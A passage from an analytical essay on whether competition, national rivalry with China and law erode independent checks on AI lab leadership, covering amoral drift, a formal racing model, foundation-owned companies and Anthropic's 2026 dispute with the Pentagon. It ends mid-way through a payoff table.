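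Evaluators also lack the power that defines a check, since they can publish their findings but cannot stop a release. Even their ability to inform the public is limited. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI lab. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or almost 900 for each of the six METR researchers. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while an AI lab can let its agreement with evaluators lapse, with some embarrassment.

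## Selection: whether competition removes checked governance

A check that costs a lab money and wins it few customers could still last for decades if nothing forced the lab to give it up. If competition removes checks, it does so through selection, the process by which some organizational forms become more common because firms that have them grow faster, survive longer or attract more imitators.

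### Three channels of selection, and drift

Competition could make checked governance rarer through three channels:

- Closure or shrinkage: checked labs go out of business, or grow so much more slowly than founder-run labs that they stop mattering.
- Conversion: a checked lab abolishes its check and carries on under another form.
- Copying: people who start new labs imitate founder-run companies and avoid trusts and foundations.

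Drift differs from all of these because the governance structure stays in place while its effect weakens. A trust could keep all its legal powers but spend years choosing directors who never disagree with management. The number of labs with trusts would not change. A law requiring every lab to have a trust would stop conversion but do little about drift.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applied their argument to AI labs in 2025. Hart and Zingales described a listed company with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers $5 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting more. A shareholder with 100 shares would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution, so she would refuse the extra $500 if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only one chance in 10,000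 of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth 10 cents to her, so she sells. Most other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and start polluting before a bidder appears. Many also believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, so the company can drift even without the threat of a bid.

Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could resist drift with a clause in the company's charter, a board like a charitable foundation's, or shares with unequal votes. Founder control is therefore one of their remedies, at least while the founder cares about the mission. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its founders' 50.1%. According to The Standard, its filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

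The Harvard chapter argues that the main danger to private AI labs comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own valuable shares and whom the company cannot do without. Hostile bidders are a smaller danger because these labs have few shareholders. Salaried employees and suppliers who are owed money normally prefer a cautious company, because they could lose their jobs or their money if a gamble fails, but shares give them a large gain if it succeeds. By this account, OpenAI and Anthropic limited their investors' power but left a stronger group free to push for profit. The chapter explains Altman's return in 2023 this way, though it acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside OpenAI.

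The chapter considers two ways to weaken this pressure. A lab could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets over three years, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But some dangers may take decades to appear, and few recruits would wait that long for their pay. A lab could also borrow money to pay staff in cash. It could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. But too few investors want such bonds to fund an AI lab, and the chapter concludes that drift may be inevitable.

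Anthropic's listing gave it the scattered shareholders whom Hart and Zingales worried about, although the founders' votes prevent those shareholders from accepting a hostile bid. They can still sell their shares, and a lower share price reduces what employees earn. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.

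### How a yearly handicap adds up

Checked labs could lose most of the market without any of them failing. Let *r* be the yearly growth factor of checked labs divided by that of founder-run labs. If founder-run labs double in size each year, an *r* of 0.9 means that checked labs grow 1.8 times, or by 80%. Starting from a share *s* of the market, checked labs have this share after *t* years:

share = s × rᵗ ÷ (s × rᵗ + 1 − s)

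The table starts from equal shares.

| Growth factor relative to founder-run labs | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Years until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 47% | 45% | 109 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 26% | 21 |
| 0.7 | 14% | 3% | 6 |

If founder-run labs doubled in size every year, the checked labs in the middle row would still grow to nineteen times their starting size in five years. Few boards would abolish a check while the company was growing that fast. Conversion becomes more likely when growth slows, because the same ratio then leads to layoffs. If founder-run labs grow by 10% a year, checked labs with an *r* of 0.9 shrink by 1% a year.

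Whether the handicap repeats every year matters more than its size in any one year. A check that shrinks a lab by 10% only once leaves checked labs with 47% of the market permanently. A delayed release might be a one-time loss if customers return when the model comes out. The loss would compound if the lab needed the missing revenue to buy computers for its next model, or if labs could use better AI to build still better AI. Anthropic's stated plan to automate its own research makes compounding more plausible, since a lab that starts later would also have a weaker system doing the research.

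The formula also treats each group as growing at a steady average rate, but so far the checked group with mission guardians has only two companies. After five years at 0.9, a single year in which the checked labs grew about 1.7 times as fast as their rivals would restore equal shares. With so few firms, luck and good research could hide even a large handicap for a decade.

### A race that punishes caution

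Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of why competing teams might neglect safety. The race works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A higher *µ* makes skill more important than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
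4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra disaster risk of *ε*, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one race in *n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

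s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each gives less weight to the risk that its own victory would bring.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and weak teams neglect safety. If every team knows everyone's capability, the best team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 2.

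| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams does not always raise the risk. When *µ* is 4, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

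Among the three cases, the AI industry in 2026 is closest to the one in which all labs know each other's capabilities. Labs can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, and public rankings show who is ahead. In that case, the leader takes only as much care as it can without falling behind.

The model has no boards or trusts, but it can represent a lab that must always choose complete safety. Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If neither team has to be safe, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team must choose complete safety and its rival knows this, the rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The rival then wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%, because the rival doesn't need to give up much safety to compete with a slower opponent.

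The bound team loses more often, but it is better off by its own standards. It now builds a successful AI in one race out of three, compared with one in four when both teams were reckless. Selection would still work against it, because investors and imitators follow whoever wins. The result also holds only if the rival believes that the bound team cannot change its mind. A check that management cannot remove is meant to make that believable.

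Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertainty about rivals, differences in enmity between teams and how labs gradually respond to one another. It also assumes a single race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real labs release new AI models every few months, and the one in second place still earns billions. In the model, safety always slows a team down and never attracts customers, and teams never start up, close or change their governance. The model can therefore explain why every lab, including founder-run ones, might cut precautions, but not why one organizational form would replace another.

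The paper recommends merging teams, or building enough trust to reduce enmity. The labs' matched pledges on outside evaluators are a small step of that kind. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. There is no public sign that OpenAI has acted on this promise.

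### The record since 2019

Competition has not clearly driven most of the changes in how labs are governed.

| Date | Change | Channel | Effect on the check | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI adds a for-profit arm under its nonprofit | Conversion | Weaker | Strong, since it needed money to keep up |
| 2023 | Anthropic adds its trust | Conversion | Stronger | None apparent |
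| November 2023 | OpenAI loses most of the directors who dismissed Altman | Drift | Weaker | Partial, since staff could move to Microsoft |
| May 2024 | xAI gives up its benefit-corporation status | Conversion | Almost none | Unknown |
| 2023 to 2026 | New labs start without mission guardians | Copying | Fewer labs with checks | Unclear |
| May 2025 | OpenAI drops its plan to end nonprofit control | Conversion, abandoned | Preserved | It favoured the plan, and state officials resisted |
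| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its pledge to pause | Drift | Weaker | Strong |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains a board majority | Reverse of drift | Stronger | None apparent |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's founders gain 50.1% of the general vote | Conversion | Weaker | Indirect, through the listing |

None of the entries is a case of a lab closing or shrinking. No lab with a mission guardian has closed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly. But investors have been eager to put money into AI throughout, so even a lab with a serious handicap could probably have survived. A long shortage of capital would be a harder test of whether labs with mission guardians can survive.

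OpenAI has changed form more than any other lab, each time to make raising money easier. When it announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, Altman told reporters that fundraising would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", but that its mission was a reason not to become one, according to Fortune (2025). Former employees and charities had also petitioned two attorneys general to block the original plan to end nonprofit control, so commitment to the mission is not the only explanation for the decision. OpenAI was under pressure to convert, and the law partly restrained it.

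xAI shows how little a legal label can mean. Musk registered the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's effect on society every year, and xAI to publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its mission, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. A year later Fortune still listed xAI among the companies that had chosen the form. xAI lost a duty to report, but no one lost the power to overrule Musk, because no one had ever had it. The change is therefore weak evidence that competition removes checks.

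### The labs founded since 2023

xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all started in 2023. Safe Superintelligence followed in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and then came David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop. There is no public sign that any of these seven has given a trust or foundation power over its board.

Two of their founders, Sutskever and Murati, had seen a mission guardian use its power at OpenAI in 2023. Murati's company is a PBC, but she reportedly has the deciding vote on its board. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, said at its launch that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure, because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Under that plan the company faces no pressure from customers, but its investors still expect a return.

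Seven labs are too few to prove a trend. If one new lab in four would normally adopt a guardian, there would be a 13% chance that none of the seven did. That chance would fall below 5% only with eleven labs. Like the older labs, the seven are not independent cases.

Even a clear trend would not show that founders avoid guardians because labs with guardians do badly. Start-up founders in most industries try to keep control, and people who left large labs to follow their own ideas have a particular reason to do so. Anthropic's success might eventually encourage imitators, but the company listed too recently to have influenced any of these seven labs. The four founded after 2023 could more easily have learned from OpenAI's crisis, in which the board nearly destroyed the company it was supposed to guide.

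### Anthropic's changed pledge and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its caution now depends on its lead, which is almost exactly what the race model predicts when everyone knows who is ahead.

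This is the clearest case in the table of competition weakening a restraint, because the new rule refers to competitors directly. Anthropic's legal form did not change, so a count of companies with trusts would not have shown the change. The trust did not prevent it. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the board had to approve any revision after consulting the trust, and directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority.

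A pledge to pause unilaterally is also hard to defend if the pause would let a less careful lab take over. In the two-team example, binding one team lowers the chance of disaster only from 50% to about 44% if its rival does not change, and Anthropic may have doubted that its rivals would take more care. Anthropic has not clearly become more reckless since. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and paused some training environments in the summer. But both decisions were voluntary, and outsiders have less to hold the company to if it decides differently next time.

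*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost considers the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, yet they govern the most capable systems. Rost cannot tell whether powerful AI makes oversight fail or whether the labs wrote weak commitments. The change to Anthropic's pledge fits the second explanation, since the company could remove it by revising its own policy.

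The trust's formal power, however, grew. Anthropic's 2024 charter gave the trust the right to elect three of five directors in May 2027, or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. By the Harvard chapter's calculation, this would happen by 2025 at the latest. But the board grew to seven, and Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026. A simple theory in which competition steadily removes checks would not predict this, because Anthropic was competing as hard as ever by then. But the majority ended less than seven weeks later, when one of the directors resigned.

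Who the trustees are may matter more than how many directors they can elect. The Harvard chapter describes the original five as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people worried about AI. By late 2026 the trustees included a former central banker, and thezvi thought the trust looked like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trust may have drifted from its earlier focus, or it may have wanted people whom investors and governments would take seriously. The shareholder majority needed to override the trust rises over time because its designers expected the need for commitment to grow as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A higher threshold makes the trust harder to abolish, but it doesn't make the trustees more willing to disagree with management.

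HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. Until then, outsiders would have difficulty telling a trust that agrees with management from one that has drifted.

### Companies that foundations have owned for generations

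Northern Europe has far more experience of companies owned or controlled by foundations. J. C. Jacobsen, the founder of the Carlsberg brewery, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it inherited the brewery after he died. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns only a little over a quarter of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about three quarters of the votes. At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares, while a separate trust with almost no claim on the profits holds nearly all the votes. Like Anthropic's trust, Bosch's arrangement separates voting power from financial interest, though Bosch has no public shareholders.

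Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, changed owners and managers less often, and borrowed less. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite an estimate, also from Danish data, that such companies are about six times as likely as others to survive for forty years. The yearly difference behind such a figure is modest. If 98.7% of foundation-owned companies and 94.4% of others survived each year, about 59% and 10% would remain after forty years.

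Survival rates may overstate how well foundation-owned companies do. A company that another firm buys can disappear from the records even if it was doing well, and a foundation can refuse to sell. Founders are also more likely to hand a foundation a healthy company than a failing one. Profits are a better test. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed at least as well as other listed companies, and Markus Herrmann and Günter Franke (2002) found much the same in Germany.

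According to work by Thomsen and Henry Hansmann cited in the Harvard chapter, these foundations seem to be more effective when their directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little separation. Anthropic's trustees are separate from management, but they serve one-year terms, and two had left by early 2025, so the trustees may never come to feel like owners.

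Money is the main reason to doubt that the Danish record applies to AI labs. A company that pays for its growth from its own profits can grow only at this rate:

growth rate = return on equity × share of profits kept

Equity here means the money that the owners have put in or left in the business. A brewery that earns 12% on its equity and keeps 70% of its profits can grow by 8.4% a year without outside money. A lab that doubles in size each year would need a return of at least 100%, so it has to sell shares, and each sale gives investors a chance to ask for changes. Carlsberg faced this problem on a smaller scale. Its foundation had to own more than half of the company until 2007, when the foundation changed its charter so that it could keep control with a much smaller stake. Carlsberg then raised money from shareholders to help buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation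 kept its votes and gave up much of its claim on profits, as OpenAI's nonprofit later did.

Most of these companies also grew in slower industries, and their foundations rarely had to choose between the mission and a good product. The Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research from its dividends, so selling more beer serves its mission, whereas an AI safety mission may require a lab to sell less.

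Few foundation-owned companies have existed in America since the 1970s, according to the Harvard chapter. This is largely because a 1969 tax law limited how much of a business private foundations could own, so the rarity of these companies there is poor evidence that they could not compete.

Novo Nordisk is the best recent example of a foundation-controlled company in a fast race. Its weight-loss drugs made it Europe's most valuable company, but the American firm Eli Lilly overtook it in that market, and Novo's market value fell by more than half from its 2024 peak. In 2025 the company replaced its chief executive under pressure from the foundation. When the foundation and the board disagreed about how quickly to change the board's membership, the chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chairman of the board. The foundation kept its control and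 used it to make the company move faster. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of its company and depends on that stake to pay for its charitable work, so it could be tempted to do the same if OpenAI fell behind. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so a falling share price would give them less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

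## National rivalry: whether competition with China justifies fewer checks

Governments want to win the competition in AI as much as companies do, and some American officials and executives argue that the country cannot afford anything that slows its labs. Applied to checks on the people who run those labs, the argument has four steps:

1. The United States and China compete for leadership in AI.
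2. Checks slow American labs.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American lead without checks.
4. The checks should therefore yield.

The argument also assumes that slowing one lab slows the whole country, and that America's lead is small enough for the delay to matter.

### Who makes the argument

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The White House described a "race to achieve global dominance" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In an executive order that December, Donald Trump wrote that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". When the heads of several labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

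The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing" and asked for relief from state laws. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he, like OpenAI, stood to gain from lighter rules.

These statements are about laws and regulators, and none is a call to abolish Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. But someone who thinks a legally required safety test takes too much time has the same reason to object when a trustee asks for one.

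Dario Amodei accepts that the rivalry is real, but has argued that the United States should withhold advanced chips from China to give democracies time to build powerful AI carefully. He has an interest in this too, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's competitors.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. An American model also led in September 2026 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, just ahead of models from the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and Moonshot. All three Chinese models can be downloaded by anyone, and the comparison could be missing a stronger Chinese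 model that cannot.

A check uses up more of a seven-month lead if its delays accumulate. The imaginary lab's check delayed each of its six releases a year by a quarter of a month. If the next model still starts on time, the United States is never more than about a week behind where it would have been, which is less than 4% of the lead. If each delay also pushes back the next model, and every American lab has the same check, the United States loses a month and a half every year, and the lead would be gone in under five years.

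### Who controls the Chinese developers

DeepSeek best fits the image of an unchecked rival, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns most of it and has funded it from his hedge fund. Control varies among the large listed companies. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, has a majority of its votes. Nobody has a majority at Tencent, where the founder owns less than a tenth of the shares and the largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the directors and chooses its own new members. The partnership resembles Anthropic's trust, except that the partners help run the company and own shares in it. No leading Chinese developer is known to have a mission guardian.

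But the Chinese state can overrule any of these founders. In November 2020 regulators halted the listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had recently criticised them in public. A state-backed fund owns 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and can name one of its three directors. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". A 2017 law obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services when asked.

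State pressure can also slow a lab down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek lost months before going back to Nvidia's chips, a longer delay than any trustee is known to have caused at an American lab.

Chinese labs answer to a government that their founders cannot dismiss. Its oversight serves political control and industrial self-reliance at least as much as safety, and its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but not research or internal use. American labs could be as free as their Chinese rivals without abolishing their own checks.

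### Whether one lab's check slows the country

If several American labs are close to the front, a delay at one of them costs the country less than it costs the lab. The national loss is roughly:

national delay = the smaller of (the leading lab's delay) and (its lead over the next American lab)

If the leading American lab holds a model back for nine weeks and another American lab is two weeks behind it, the country loses only two weeks. It loses nothing if the lab that pauses was not in the lead. On 7 September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, so either company could have paused then without setting the country back.

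If a lab paused, others could use much of its equipment. Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that can be ended on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If Anthropic gave up the chips, Musk could use them for xAI.

The formula fails if the other labs slow down too, either because they copy the careful lab or because a law imposes the same check on all of them. The country then loses the full nine weeks. The rivalry argument is therefore much stronger against a law that binds every lab than against a trust at one company.

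### Theft, accidents and one person's judgement

A lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Governments are much more capable than either. Security has presumably improved since 2024, but a board that refused to approve a training run until the lab could protect the resulting model would still be defending the national lead.

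Rivals can also copy a model by using it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own systems on Claude's answers, collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Copying a model this way requires access to it, so Anthropic denied Chinese labs the chance to copy Claude Mythos Preview by limiting access at first. Delaying the public release may even have lengthened the American lead.

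Speed can also cause setbacks that take longer than a review would have, as when OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. The government itself caused one of the year's longer interruptions on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but disabled both models for every customer until the restrictions ended 18 days later.

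Founder control risks making national security depend on one person's opinions. During the war in Ukraine, Musk refused a request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service near Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. No one at SpaceX could overrule him, whether or not he was right.

The third premise, that a Chinese lead would be worse, involves values as well as facts. Removing checks makes sense on its own terms only if:

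fall in the chance of a Chinese lead × harm from a Chinese lead > rise in the chance of a disaster × harm from the disaster

If removing the checks made a Chinese lead two percentage points less likely and a disaster half a point more likely, the trade would be worth making only if the disaster were less than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a leading Chinese lab would cause a disaster of its own, which would strengthen the case for speed. But the benefit of an American lead depends on what Americans do with it. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and wanted firm limits on AI abuses inside democracies too.

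### The US–China dialogue on AI

The rivalry would put less pressure on everyone to weaken checks if the two governments could restrain each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, and the two sides planned another exchange by November.

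A channel for incidents could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down. Trump's remark about brakes came within days of the announcement. The talks do weaken the claim that China would never discuss limits. They also have one small precedent in the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

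### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government's clearest attack on a lab's limits in 2026 was over military use of a model. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not see these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

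That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI makes possible. From December he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

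On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic argued that the letter it received was much narrower than Hegseth's post, because it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they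 were "very close" on the contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 statute on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
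| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Sets aside the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work |
| Next step | No appeal against the August ruling by early September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

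In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the conduct of a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He read the 2018 law as making a supplier's good intentions irrelevant,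 according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop foreign saboteurs, and that contractors would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The rulings also rest on different views of the technology. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had it, so its two limits were only written terms. Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery. Both can be right. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal some refusals but might miss a rare one in battle.

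The dispute was still open in late November. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

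### Who refused, and what it cost

Amodei conducted the negotiations, met Hegseth with Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, and announced the refusal. Lin's account of the facts mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The trustees may have supported Amodei in private, but there is no sign that they forced him to refuse. He would apparently have refused without the trust, so the loss is not a governance handicap as defined here. The trust may matter more in future, because directors chosen by trustees without a stake in the company would find it easier to back a costly refusal than directors who answered only to investors.

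The refusal cost Anthropic little directly but may cost it a lot indirectly. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. All its government contracts bring in less than 1% of yearly revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers raised concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

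Anthropic was suing when it made that forecast, so it had a reason to estimate high. Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked most of the measures within a month, and the company's sales and fundraising grew rapidly that spring. Press reports said Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps just after the refusal, which suggests that Anthropic won some customers. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning in October that it "may experience material revenue losses", but no public figure separates the actual loss from other influences on its revenue.

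Anthropic still faced political risk after the contract ended. On 20 November, the day after the company's first day of trading, Michael told CNBC that it was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost, links the interview to a fall in the shares, which traded that morning at about $87.63, roughly 10% below the previous close. Many newly listed shares fall after a strong first day, so the interview may have had little to do with the drop.

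The case gives the rivalry argument only limited support. Trump and Hegseth did not mention China in their announcements, and they complained about who decides how the military uses AI. If national speed had been the priority, the government would have had little reason to bar its own forces from a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities". CNBC reported that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. The Pentagon also had a replacement within hours, when OpenAI announced its own agreement. A lab that is alone in keeping a limit can therefore lose business without stopping the use it objects to.

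A trust or foundation can protect a chief executive from investors who want him to give way, but it has no power over a government, so no trustee could have stopped Hegseth from threatening Anthropic's other customers. The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for any lab that wants people to believe its promises. Katsas thought the Pentagon had grounds for worry because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. By his reasoning, a lab that could not enforce its limits would have been a safer supplier, though the people those limits protect would have had much less reason to trust it.

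## Law: whether checks need a mandate to survive

The Pentagon used two statutes against a lab that kept its limits. Legislators could instead require every lab to have a body that can enforce limits. Supporters argue that a voluntary check puts a lab at a disadvantage to rivals without one. Fried and Reiter doubt that most firms will install mission guardians voluntarily.

### A rule that labs would not adopt alone

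A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if all of them acted, but nobody gains by acting alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues say AI labs face this problem because each can slow only its own work.

Suppose that two labs, A and B, are deciding whether to have a check. The figures are invented:

- Running the check costs a lab *a* = $0.75 billion a year, whatever its rival does.
- A lab that has a check while its rival has none loses another *r* = $2 billion of business to the rival.
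- Each check saves both labs *b* = $1 billion a year in expected losses, because a disaster at either lab would bring lawsuits and public anger to both.

The table shows what lab A gains or loses each year, compared with neither lab having a check.

| | Lab B has a check | Lab B has no check |
|---|---|---|
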